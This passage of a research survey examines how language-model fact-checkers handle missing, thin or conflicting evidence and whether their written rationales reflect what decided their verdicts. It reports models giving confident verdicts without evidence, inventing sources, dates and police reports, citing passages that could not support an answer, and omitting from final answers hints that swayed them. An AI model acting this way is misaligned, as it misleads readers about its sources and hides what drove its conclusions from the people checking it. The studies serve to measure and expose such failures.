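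This conclusion is doubtful because every claim in the set is true. A model that answered "support" whenever it was given a passage would score 100% without using the passage's content. Adding false claims about recent events, with evidence against them, would show whether Llama3-8B was using the evidence or answering "support" regardless.

The prior verdicts are more informative, because many of the models consistently denied these events even though they could not remember them. GPT-4o-mini gave the same wrong verdict every time on 86% of the recent claims it got wrong, and Phi-4 did so on 95% of its own. Consistency can therefore come from a habit of refuting unfamiliar claims, and a system that took it as a sign of knowledge would skip the search even when it remembered nothing about the claim.

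### Choosing between memory and evidence by stability

Sun and colleagues use the stability of a model's answers in another way, to decide whether to trust the evidence. Their method asks the model about a claim five times without evidence and five times with it, and records p, the probability of the answer "true", each time. It then measures how much p varies within each set of answers, using a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

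JSD = H(average p) − average H(p)

Here H is entropy, which is highest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. The divergence is zero if p is the same every time and grows as the answers vary more. The method subtracts the divergence with evidence from the divergence without it. If the result is at or below a threshold between −0.08 and −0.06, the evidence has made the answers much less stable, and the method keeps the verdict from memory. Otherwise it uses the verdict based on the evidence.

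One of their examples is the claim that high school students arrested on campus are twice as likely not to graduate. The model answered "support" every time from memory, with a divergence of 0.0011. Adding a garbled passage about school dropouts raised the divergence to 0.2239 and changed the verdict to "refute". The difference between the two divergences, about −0.223, is far below the threshold, so the method returned to "support", which was correct.

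Sun and colleagues tested the method on six models and averaged its accuracy when given correct evidence and when given false evidence. It beat every alternative on four of the models, with the largest gain on Mistral-7B (57.08%, compared with 50.50% for the next best method). Its accuracy ranged from 57% to 63%, which is modest for a task with only two possible verdicts.

When GPT-4o-mini answered from memory, its right and wrong answers were about equally stable. Stability helped distinguish them only when the model was also given correct evidence, because its right answers then varied less than its wrong ones. So the method may help detect a misleading page, but it can't determine whether the memory it falls back on is sound. It also can't abstain, since it always returns one of the two verdicts.

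### Whether labelling remembered claims would be enough

Deng and colleagues treat memory as interference because it makes a verdict reflect something other than the evidence. But a fact-checker could still use what it remembers if it labeled it separately from the evidence. For example, it could write, "The sources do not settle this claim. From memory, it is probably true." The reader would then know which part of the answer to check.

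Models seldom label their memories in this way. Abbas and colleagues changed values in retrieved passages to see whether a model answered from the passage or from memory. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. In the four larger models they tested, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same rate as for answers from the passages. The cited passage could not have supplied the answer, because the researchers had replaced the value in it.

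Qwen2.5-14B sometimes produced something close to the label a reader would need. In 25.7% of cases, its answer included the altered value, the value it remembered and an objection that the source seemed wrong. The other five models did this in fewer than 1% of cases.

Adding the labels afterwards is also difficult. Programs that check whether a passage supports an answer did no better than chance at identifying which answers came from memory. The most promising methods compared the model's word probabilities with and without the passages. But when Abbas and colleagues used such a comparison to flag answers, at most 45% of the flags were right. One reason is that a model can take a fact from a passage even when it could have produced that fact from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without the passages, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them.

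A developer can avoid this problem by having the model check the claim twice, first without evidence and then against the evidence, and reporting both verdicts. The first verdict can't have come from a retrieved page, but the second would still need evidence ablation, because telling a model to use only the evidence doesn't stop it from drawing on memory.

Labelling a verdict "from memory" would meet the objection that the model misleads readers about its sources, but it wouldn't make the verdict correct or give readers a way to verify it. The label may also be inaccurate. GPT-4o-mini stated that its knowledge ended in October 2023, but it still judged a claim about Everton's last match at Goodison Park, on 18 May 2025, to be supported. The claim was true, but the model had inferred it from the club's plans to move and the usual end of the football season. A firm verdict about the Elderwick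 fair would be more accurately labelled "a guess", since a model would have even less information to infer it from.

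## How often models give a verdict on missing, thin or contradictory evidence

How often models give a decisive verdict without good evidence depends on what is wrong with the evidence and on whether the prompt offers a way to abstain. Deng and colleagues tested whether a model keeps a verdict it reached with complete evidence after some of that evidence is deleted. Other experiments give the model inadequate evidence from the start, which is closer to what happens when a real search fails.

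### When the search finds nothing

Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, recorded what GPT-4o did when a search returned nothing. They had GPT-4o and another model, GLM, write news stories from prompts that contained an error, such as the wrong date for a tennis final. Some stories described impossible events, such as the return of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, who died in 2020. The researchers manually split the stories into single claims and checked each one. GPT-4o then judged the 697 claims from its own stories, first from memory and then with up to five Google results per claim.

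| Outcome | From memory (697 claims) | With search (697) | Search returned results (583) | Search returned nothing (114) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, reasoning sound or not given | 344 (49%) | 482 (69%) | 424 (73%) | 58 (51%) |
| Right verdict, wrong reasoning | 5 (1%) | 11 (2%) | 5 (1%) | 6 (5%) |
| Wrong verdict | 33 (5%) | 92 (13%) | 82 (14%) | 10 (9%) |
| No verdict | 315 (45%) | 112 (16%) | 72 (12%) | 40 (35%) |

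(The paper prints the ten wrong verdicts in the last column as 0.9%, but 10 out of 114 is 8.8%.)

Search made GPT-4o give a verdict much more often, but it also raised the share of verdicts that were wrong from 8.6% when the model answered from memory to 15.7%.

When the search returned nothing, the model still gave a verdict on 74 of the 114 claims, or 65%. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be between about 56% and 73%. Sixteen of the 74 verdicts were wrong or rested on wrong reasoning.

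One of the 114 claims attributed a quotation to Michael Driscoll, the town manager of Watertown, Massachusetts. GPT-4o replied that the claim was false because the president of the town council had said it. The quotation came from a machine-written story, so "false" was probably right, but the model had no search result that named the council president. For another claim, about a basketball player's social-media post, GPT-4o described what "the provided snippets" indicated, although the search had provided none. It called the claim false at the start of that reply and accurate at the end.

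Yao and colleagues suspect that their prompt encouraged guessing. It introduced the evidence with the words "Here are the related search snippets", and the model may have taken an empty list after those words as a hint that nothing supports the claim. The prompt also allowed only two answers, "accurate or false", so the model had to depart from the instructions in the 40 cases where it gave no verdict.

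Of the 697 claims, 532 (76%) were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have been right more often than GPT-4o with search, which gave the right verdict on 71%. If the 74 claims had the same mix, answering "false" to all of them would have produced about 56 right verdicts, compared with GPT-4o's 64. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 114 claims were false. The proportion may well have been higher than 76%, since an invented event is less likely to produce search results.

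Changes in the other verdicts also point to a tilt towards "false". Search raised the number of right verdicts on false claims from 206 to 381. On the 165 true claims, it lowered the number from 143 to 112 and raised the number of wrong verdicts from 4 to 24. (One right verdict on a true claim had wrong reasoning.)

All the net gain from search therefore came from false claims. This would happen if the model tended to treat weak search results as refutation, but irrelevant results could also have misled it about true claims.

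Some verdicts given after a search found nothing may have been justified. One of the stories reported a trade of the basketball star Stephen Curry, which the press would have covered widely, so the lack of coverage is good evidence that it didn't happen. It is weaker evidence against a town manager's remark, which can easily go unrecorded.

Models don't always give a verdict when a search finds nothing useful. When Pavlíček and colleagues' small stores contained nothing on a claim's subject, their system abstained on 38 of 39 claims. Its prompt offered "not enough information" as a label, and its search returned passages on other subjects, whereas GPT-4o's returned an empty list. Either difference could explain the gap. Repeating GPT-4o's empty searches with an abstention label in the prompt would show how much of the 65% was due to the prompt's wording.

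### When the evidence is thin

Most of GPT-4o's errors came after a search had returned results. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to empty searches. In one case, GPT-4o called false a claim that the pianist Bruce Liu played Chopin's first concerto in the final of a competition, citing a snippet that paired his name with the second concerto.

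To measure how often a model gives a verdict on thin evidence, someone has to read the evidence it retrieved and judge whether it was enough. Counting wrong verdicts would miss the ones that were right by luck. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which seven teams' systems checked 1,000 new claims, using a single graphics card and at most a minute per claim. Evaluators, most of them from the competing teams, read samples of the retrieved evidence and chose the verdict it justified.

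| Evaluators' verdict on the evidence | System answered "supported" | "Refuted" | "Not enough evidence" | "Conflicting evidence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 80.4% | 11.8% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Refuted | 12.9% | 77.2% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| Not enough evidence | 29.7% | 40.5% | 24.3% | 5.4% |
| Conflicting evidence | 23.5% | 64.7% | 5.9% | 5.9% |

The systems gave a decisive verdict in 70% of the cases where the evaluators found the evidence insufficient. But they abstained more often when the evidence was insufficient than when it settled the claim, so they had some ability to tell the two apart.

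This is the most direct measurement of the problem in fact-checking, but it is rough. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 37 cases, 26 of which received a decisive verdict, so the true rate could be from about 54% to 83%. Evaluators can also disagree about how much evidence is enough. Pavlíček and colleagues used another method and got a similar result. When their system searched the full collections, it gave decisive verdicts on 48 of the 65 claims (74%) that annotators had labelled "not enough information".

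### Questions that have no answer

Studies of question answering offer larger samples. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues (2024) distinguished questions that could be answered from the retrieved passages from those that couldn't. Google's small Gemma model answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when it had no passages and 66.1% when it had insufficient ones. Larger models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well with sufficient passages but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the passages were insufficient.

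Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested how search affects whether models abstain from answering. They assembled nearly 1,200 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for length and subject. Nine models answered with and without a tool that could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question. Another model judged whether they answered the answerable questions correctly and abstained on the unanswerable ones.

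Search raised the models' accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but they abstained less often on unanswerable ones. The abstention rate fell by about six percentage points, from 53.6% to 47.7%. The 53.6% is the average of the nine models' individual figures, though the paper gives the rate without search as 54.7%.

Nearly two-thirds of that fall came from one model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models abstained an average of 52.7% of the time without search and 50.2% with it, and one of them, Kimi-K2, abstained slightly more often when it could search. That 2.5-point difference is small for a test whose automatic judge agreed with human annotators 84% of the time.

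The type of question matters too. The table gives the average abstention rates, with and without Hermes3-3B.

| Type of unanswerable question | All nine models, no search | All nine, with search | Other eight, no search | Other eight, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?") | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
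| Missing context ("What is the capital of Georgia?") | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.1% |

Of the three kinds of question, those with unknown answers are the closest to a claim with missing evidence. A fact-checker could simply refute the claim that tigers lay eggs. Search made no real difference on the questions with unknown answers, where the eight models failed to abstain more than a third of the time with or without it. The finding that search discourages abstention therefore depends heavily on one small model and on kinds of question that fact-checkers seldom face.

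Xie and colleagues also found that OpenAI's o4-mini abstained less often as it was allowed more searches. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high lowered its abstention rate only slightly, from 46.6% to 45.4%. Noisy search results made matters worse, while results containing evidence against giving an answer made models abstain more.

### Scores on the labels for inconclusive evidence

Fact-checking competitions score systems separately on claims that annotators labelled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". Akhtar and colleagues report that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either label. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition on claims that combine text with pictures, where teams could use much stronger models.

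| Competition and system | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC: winner (Qwen3-14B) | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| AVeriTeC: average of seven teams | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| AVerImaTeC: winner (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| AVerImaTeC: second place (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| AVerImaTeC: third place (GPT-5.1) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
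| AVerImaTeC: organisers' baseline (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

In both competitions, a verdict earned credit only if the system also retrieved enough of the evidence that the annotators had recorded. The AVeriTeC threshold was half of the facts in that evidence, and most systems often missed it, which is why even "supported" claims averaged only 0.22. A system could therefore abstain correctly and still score nothing, so a score of 0.1 does not mean that it abstained on only a tenth of the claims.

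The samples are also tiny. AVeriTeC's test set had about 42 "not enough evidence" claims and 17 "conflicting evidence" claims, and AVerImaTeC's had about 21 and 7. The 0.29 for Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore represents two claims out of about seven. The organisers' baseline was the weakest system overall but did best on "not enough evidence" claims, getting about four right.

Some AVeriTeC teams never used the two labels for inconclusive evidence, so a score of zero on them can reflect a developer's decision. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) explains the reasoning of one entrant in the first AVeriTeC competition. The team's system labelled 41.5% of 200 development claims correctly when it could use all four labels, while versions limited to "supported" or "refuted" reached 70.5% to 72.0%. Because the other two labels each applied to fewer than 8% of development claims, the team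 decided that "it is always best to guess another label".

That decision follows from the scoring, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. But the 41.5% shows that the system used the extra labels poorly when it had them. Its F1 was only 0.148 on "not enough evidence" and fell from about 0.82 to 0.59 on "refuted". It must have given the extra labels to many claims that the annotators considered settled.

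Team EFC's AVeriTeC system assigned the two labels for inconclusive evidence based on how closely the retrieved text matched the claim, without using its language model. It scored 0 on both labels. SANCTUARY, which treats a lack of evidence as refutation in its final prompt, scored 0.02 on "not enough evidence" claims.

Cao and colleagues report that every team's system could choose any of the four labels, so the low scores on AVerImaTeC can't be because systems left some labels out. They attribute the scores partly to the small number of claims and partly to the difficulty of reasoning about insufficient or conflicting evidence. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 are newer than the models in most of this research, although their developers have since released stronger ones.

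### When sources contradict one another

When sources contradicted each other, the AVeriTeC systems usually gave a verdict for one side instead of reporting the disagreement. The bottom row of the evaluators' table appears to cover 17 such cases, of which 15 were labelled "supported" or "refuted" and only one "conflicting evidence".

Training a program to recognise conflicting evidence has proved difficult. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports an F1 close to zero on the label for such claims, for every version of the system that the team tried. The team then trained a separate classifier solely to detect this label, but it failed too. Fewer than 7% of the training claims carried the label, so the classifier had few examples to learn from. The label also covers cherry-picked claims, whose sources need not disagree.

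Picking a side is reasonable when one source is much more reliable than the other. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, tested whether models pick the right side. To build their dataset, CONFACT, they turned 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had found to be true or false into yes-or-no questions and collected the top ten Google results for each. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 of the claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these.

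One of the claims is that Paul Pogba retired from international football over comments by the French president. Iran's Mehr News Agency reported the retirement, but the BBC reported that Pogba had called the story "total fake".

Three models answered the questions using the most relevant paragraphs. The table gives their accuracy on the 287 human-confirmed conflicts, with macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", out of 100) in brackets. Always answering "no" would be right for 236 of the 287.

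| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 70.0% (63.8) | 77.7% (67.8) | 76.0% (67.9) |
| Reason in writing, then answer | 76.0% (65.5) | 72.5% (64.3) | 73.9% (68.0) |
| Answer from each paragraph, then take a majority vote | 82.9% (49.1) | 82.9% (49.1) | 82.9% (49.1) |
| Answer directly, with expert notes on each source's reliability | 72.8% (66.5) | 78.4% (68.1) | 78.4% (69.8) |
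| Always answer "no" | 82.2% (45.1) | 82.2% (45.1) | 82.2% (45.1) |

Most methods were less accurate than always answering "no". Majority voting beat that rule by less than a percentage point, and its low macro F1 suggests that it answered "no" almost every time. Notes on the sources helped each model a little. Qwen 2 had the best result, with 82.9% accuracy and a macro F1 of 70.6, when it was given both expert and machine-written notes and told to disregard unreliable sources.

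CONFACT allowed only "yes" or "no" answers, so it doesn't show how often models choose to give a verdict on contradictory evidence. It does show that such verdicts are often wrong. Llama 3.1 answered 30% of the questions incorrectly when it answered directly, even though every question had a known answer.

People find these conflicts hard too. Ge and colleagues asked four language-technology researchers to judge a sample of 20 claims. Without notes on the sources, the researchers were about 49% accurate. They often answered "unsure", an option the models did not have. The comparison therefore overstates the models' relative accuracy, because "unsure" always counted as wrong, while a forced guess is sometimes right.

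### Chatbots in public use

Tests of public chatbots use the products that people consult, but most measure accuracy on claims that fact-checkers have already settled. A chatbot can pass such a test without ever having to abstain, and its errors may occur even when enough evidence is available.

The clearest evidence about abstention comes from NewsGuard (2025). The company, which rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks ten leading chatbots about false claims in the news. In August 2024, the chatbots repeated the false claim 18% of the time, corrected it 51% of the time and declined to answer 31% of the time. A year later, they answered every prompt, repeating the false claim 35% of the time and correcting it 65% of the time. If the prompts were equally difficult in both years, slightly more than half of the answers that replaced refusals repeated the false claim, and the rest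 corrected it.

Web search became more common in chatbots over the same period. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's view that search improved some answers but that "eschewing caution has had a real cost", particularly during breaking news. Reliable reports are scarce in the first hours of a story, so prompts about breaking news probably come closest to testing how chatbots handle inconclusive evidence. The published totals don't separate these prompts from the rest.

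Chatbots did better in a more recent test. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that the American radio network ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. They chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, and wrote one neutral question about each and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages left it unchallenged more often.

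All 15 stories were false, and NewsGuard had documented each one, so a chatbot that disputed everything would have had a perfect score. A full success required a direct and accurate correction at the start of the answer, so a chatbot that only said it could not confirm a story would have failed. The 25% failure rate is therefore not an estimate of how often chatbots answer when the evidence is inconclusive. The fall from 35% in 2025 also does not prove that chatbots improved, since the two tests used different questions, products and scoring rules.

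One answer in the experiment does illustrate the problem. Researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published such a report. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI's answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, so a reader who stopped after the opening would have seen only an unsupported verdict.

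NPR also reports a link between errors and the quality of sources. Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in answers that failed to correct a falsehood than in answers that corrected one. A working paper by University of Zurich researcher Morgan Wack found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Both findings suggest that poor evidence leads to bad answers, but neither shows how often chatbots abstain when the evidence is poor.

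For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British charity Full Fact tested leading chatbots on a wider range of subjects, from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support, asking them 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. However, some presented outdated information as current, and several stated rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Those answers were overconfident, but good evidence was available for all 22 questions, so the errors don't show how chatbots respond when evidence is lacking.

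Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots repeated misinformation about fake images and false claims both before and after the charity wrote about them. The earlier answers may reflect a shortage of reliable sources, but the later ones are harder to excuse because a published fact-check was available by then.

### What a general rate would require

Fact-checkers gave verdicts despite inconclusive evidence on 3% to 74% of claims, and both extremes come from the same system. GPT-4o gave a verdict on 65% of claims after an empty search, when it had no label for abstaining. Pavlíček and colleagues' much smaller model gave one on 3% of claims when its passages were plainly irrelevant and on 74% when it searched the full collections. These rates depend so heavily on the prompt and on what the search returns that their average would not describe any real system.

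Even an exact rate for one system would not tell readers how many of its verdicts to distrust. That also depends on how often the system faces inconclusive evidence. If q is the share of claims with inconclusive evidence, r is the rate of decisive verdicts on those claims, and c is the coverage on all other claims, then the share of decisive verdicts that lack adequate evidence is:

qr / (qr + (1 − q)c)

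A fact-checker that looks safe on a benchmark could be unreliable for a local newspaper, because the share of its decisive verdicts that lack adequate evidence depends on how many claims have inconclusive evidence. Suppose it gives a decisive verdict on 70% of claims with inconclusive evidence and 90% of claims with adequate evidence. If 6% of claims have inconclusive evidence, roughly the share in AVeriTeC's latest test set, about 5% of its decisive verdicts lack adequate evidence. If the share is 50%, as it might be for small-town news, the figure rises to 44%.

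The labels in a test set probably understate q, because they describe the evidence that annotators found, and systems often find less. Only 4.2% of AVeriTeC's test claims were labelled "not enough evidence", but evaluators judged the evidence that systems found insufficient in nearly a fifth of the cases they reviewed.

The experiments show that several systems built on models from 2024 and 2025 often, and sometimes usually, gave decisive verdicts on inadequate evidence. They don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 do this, or how often it happens with the claims people ordinarily ask chatbots to check. Measuring that would require a sample of such claims, a record of everything each search returned, and readers who judged the evidence before seeing the verdict.

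## Whether the written rationale shows what decided the verdict

People who read an automated fact-check get a verdict, a rationale and perhaps some links. They seldom see everything the search returned, and they can't delete a passage and run the model again to see whether the verdict changes. They can catch an unsupported verdict if the rationale contains a claim they know is false or can look up. They are much less likely to catch one if the model answered from memory and then described a real page that happens to agree.

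### Rationales written without a search

In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 20,000 Chinese news claims from rumour-checking websites, roughly half of them true. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each explained their verdicts on 2,000 claims. Computer science students compared the 22,000 explanations with the websites' evidence and found 4,891 (22%) flawed. Two students labelled each explanation independently, and a third settled disagreements.

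| Flaw | Meaning or example | With a wrong verdict | With a right verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | Made-up grounds, such as reports in unnamed "reputable media outlets" | 1,571 | 132 | 1,703 |
| Factual inconsistency | Getting a checkable fact wrong, such as who will host the World Cup | 1,269 | 71 | 1,340 |
| Overgeneralised reasoning | Accepting a claim about a new battery because technology is advancing | 658 | 58 | 716 |
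| Under-informativeness | Too much caution to be useful | 424 | 27 | 451 |
| Context inconsistency | Misreading the claim | 294 | 68 | 362 |
| Logical inconsistency | Contradicting itself | 242 | 72 | 314 |
| Instruction inconsistency | Not doing the task | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Fabrication was the most common flaw, accounting for 35% of the flawed explanations and 8% of all explanations. One false claim was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model classified this as not a rumour, citing a police report on the killer's resentment and the local government's confirmation of 12 victims. The Jilin police had investigated and found no such case. The printed answer gives no date or title for the police report, so a reader would have nothing specific to look up.

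The models in this study had no search tool, so they wrote their rationales from memory. Inventions and factual errors made up a larger share of the flaws when the claims were newer than a model's training data, which suggests that models often fill in missing information instead of reporting that it is missing. GPT-4o's fabrication rate also depended on wording, falling to 14% when the researchers turned claims that had caused errors into questions.

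According to the counts in Guo, Yang and colleagues' study, 91.2% of flawed explanations came with wrong verdicts, and only 428 came with right ones. Their text instead gives 91.2% as the share of wrong verdicts that had flawed explanations. If about three-quarters of the 22,000 verdicts were right, which is close to the models' accuracy elsewhere in the study, fewer than 3% of the right verdicts had a flawed explanation.

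That figure is probably too low. The explanations were about three times as long as the evidence the students compared them with, so the students could easily have missed an invented detail that supported a right verdict. But some of the 451 "under-informative" explanations may not be faulty. The study's example is a statement that there is no conclusive evidence that an apple a day is good for health. Such caution may be correct when a fact-checker has no evidence.

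### Where the 80% figure comes from

Vykopal and colleagues repeat a much higher figure in their survey, saying that about 80% of fact-checking explanations contain hallucinated (invented) details when the prompt includes no worked examples. The figure comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* They had GPT-3.5-Turbo explain fact-checks from PolitiHop, a set of political claims that each require several pieces of evidence. Four annotators checked 20 of the explanations for nine kinds of error and found errors in 16 of them.

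With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The phrase "hallucinated details" also overstates the result. Only three of the nine error types involve people, events or descriptions that are missing from the source. The rest include misreporting the source, overgeneralising and mentioning irrelevant evidence, so an explanation could fail without containing invented details.

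The model also had an easier task than a fact-checker whose search has failed. It received evidence that settled the claim and, according to the prompts in the paper's appendix, the correct verdict. The 80% is therefore how often an old model made some mistake when explaining a verdict it had been given. It isn't comparable with the 22% in *CANDY*, where the models chose their own verdicts and the students had much less text to check against.

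In Kim and colleagues' study, asking the model to reason step by step made its explanations worse. The number of errors rose from 25 to 42, and only one explanation in 20 had none. The study also had GPT-4 Turbo rate explanations for faithfulness to the evidence. Its average ratings for the ordinary explanations were between 4.70 and 4.92 out of 5, and its ratings hardly agreed with the human annotators' (a correlation of 0.15 at best, where 1 is perfect agreement). A second model reading the rationale would have missed most of the errors people found.

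*RW-Post* (2025) reports a newer but also small human assessment, in which three annotators scored rationales for 40 social-media posts on unsupported reasoning, misuse of evidence and how well the rationale justified the label. The dataset's reference rationales scored between 0.94 and 1.00 out of 1, and the system AgentFact did significantly better than another system, LEMMA. The scores average the severity of errors, so they don't show what share of rationales contain an invention.

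### Reasons written to fit a verdict

A language model predicts each word from the text before it, so if it writes its verdict first, it is likely to follow with reasons that agree. Those reasons can't have influenced the verdict, because they were written after it. If the model writes its reasons first, they can influence the verdict, but the model's internal computation may already have determined the answer.

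Devasier (2026), in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, studied verdicts from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model. Most language models write from left to right, but LLaDA starts with a blank for every word and fills the blanks in any order, so a researcher can see when it chooses the verdict. Devasier gave it AVeriTeC claims with the annotators' evidence and asked for "supported" or "refuted" with a short justification. LLaDA filled in the verdict within the first few steps, even when the prompt told it to put the justification first.

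Devasier set the verdict to the wrong answer and then let the model write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification supported the right answer instead. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic (37% of all cases) and sometimes with invented facts (13%).

One of the claims was that the Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett as a Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. The evidence included her confirmation but not its date. With the verdict fixed at "refuted", the model wrote that the date was wrong and that she had been confirmed on September 26, a date it invented to justify the verdict.

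The written reasons also affected the verdict. Devasier gave LLaDA the justifications it had written for wrong verdicts, with words such as "true" and "false" hidden, and asked for a new verdict. LLaDA was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it was given the annotators' justifications. Making the model write most of its justification before choosing a verdict lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%, because errors in the justification overrode early verdicts that had been right.

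A rationale can therefore be both a product and a cause of the verdict in the same model. LLaDA is only one model, and an unusual kind, and another language model sorted the justifications into categories. But Devasier also tested Llama 3.1 8B, which writes from left to right. It was right 69.7% of the time when it gave its verdict first and 72.5% when it gave its reasons first, so most of its accuracy evidently didn't depend on the reasons it wrote.

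A model's verdict can also contradict its rationale. In Pavlíček and colleagues' Labor Day example, the rationale led to "refuted", but the model entered "supported". A reader can spot such a contradiction without outside knowledge.

Human fact-checkers don't always know how they reached a verdict either. In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), several struggled to describe their reasoning, and one mentioned instinct. When pressed, they pointed to the evidence, which they presented to the public as a logical argument. Such an argument can be sound even if it leaves out how the fact-checker first formed an opinion, because readers can follow it from the evidence to the conclusion. A model's rationale can be useful in the same way, but only if its evidence is real and sufficient.

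### Influences that models leave out

Researchers can test whether a model reports what influenced it by adding a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that in an earlier test of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

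Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint had changed a model's answer, the rate at which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint acknowledged least often, at 35.5%, was an appeal to consistency with an earlier answer, which is also the type most similar to a prior verdict.

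Readers may see only the final answer, which reveals less than the model's thinking does. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases where a model had given a wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both the thinking and the final answer for words connected with the hint.

| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the thinking and the answer | 32.4% |
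| Only in the thinking | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the most open model in the other analysis, mentioned the hint in its thinking but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did not mention it in any of 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B was much more open and mentioned the hint in its thinking alone in only 19.6% of cases.

The exact percentages depend on the method. Young counted a text as acknowledging a hint if it contained a word such as "source", "pattern" or "consistent". Long passages of thinking could include these words for other reasons, which would exaggerate the gap between the thinking and the answer. In other work on these models, Young found that three ways of judging the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

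These experiments didn't involve fact-checking, and the 2026 tests covered no closed models, but the results give reason to doubt that a rationale will mention every influence on a verdict. A remembered fact is also harder to trace than a hint, because the researcher puts the hint in the input and can search for it, while a remembered fact leaves no text there to compare with the rationale.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes earlier tests that asked models for an answer before they had finished reasoning, to find out whether the rest of the reasoning affected the answer. If the early answer matches the final one, the later steps may only describe a decision the model had already made.

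### When the reasoning contains a false fact

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the reasoning text doesn't mention it. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash without search on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions. The model answered 20.6% correctly with reasoning switched off and 27.9% with its normal reasoning. When that reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model answered 26.2% correctly.

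One question asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Without reasoning, the model incorrectly answered 2019. With reasoning, it correctly answered 2018, but the reasoning only restated the question and planned a search that the model couldn't carry out, so it didn't show where the date came from. The model also answered 2018 when given the repeated filler sentence.

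The content of the reasoning does matter in other cases. The model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it could after listing the first nine. This is risky because the model may invent some of the facts it lists. Gekhman and colleagues therefore collected 100 answers to each question and had a version of Gemini with web search check every fact in the reasoning. They excluded reasoning that contained no facts or contained facts the checker couldn't verify.

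| Question set | Right answers when every fact was true | Right answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions (questions built from simple templates) | 71.1% | 32.2% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |

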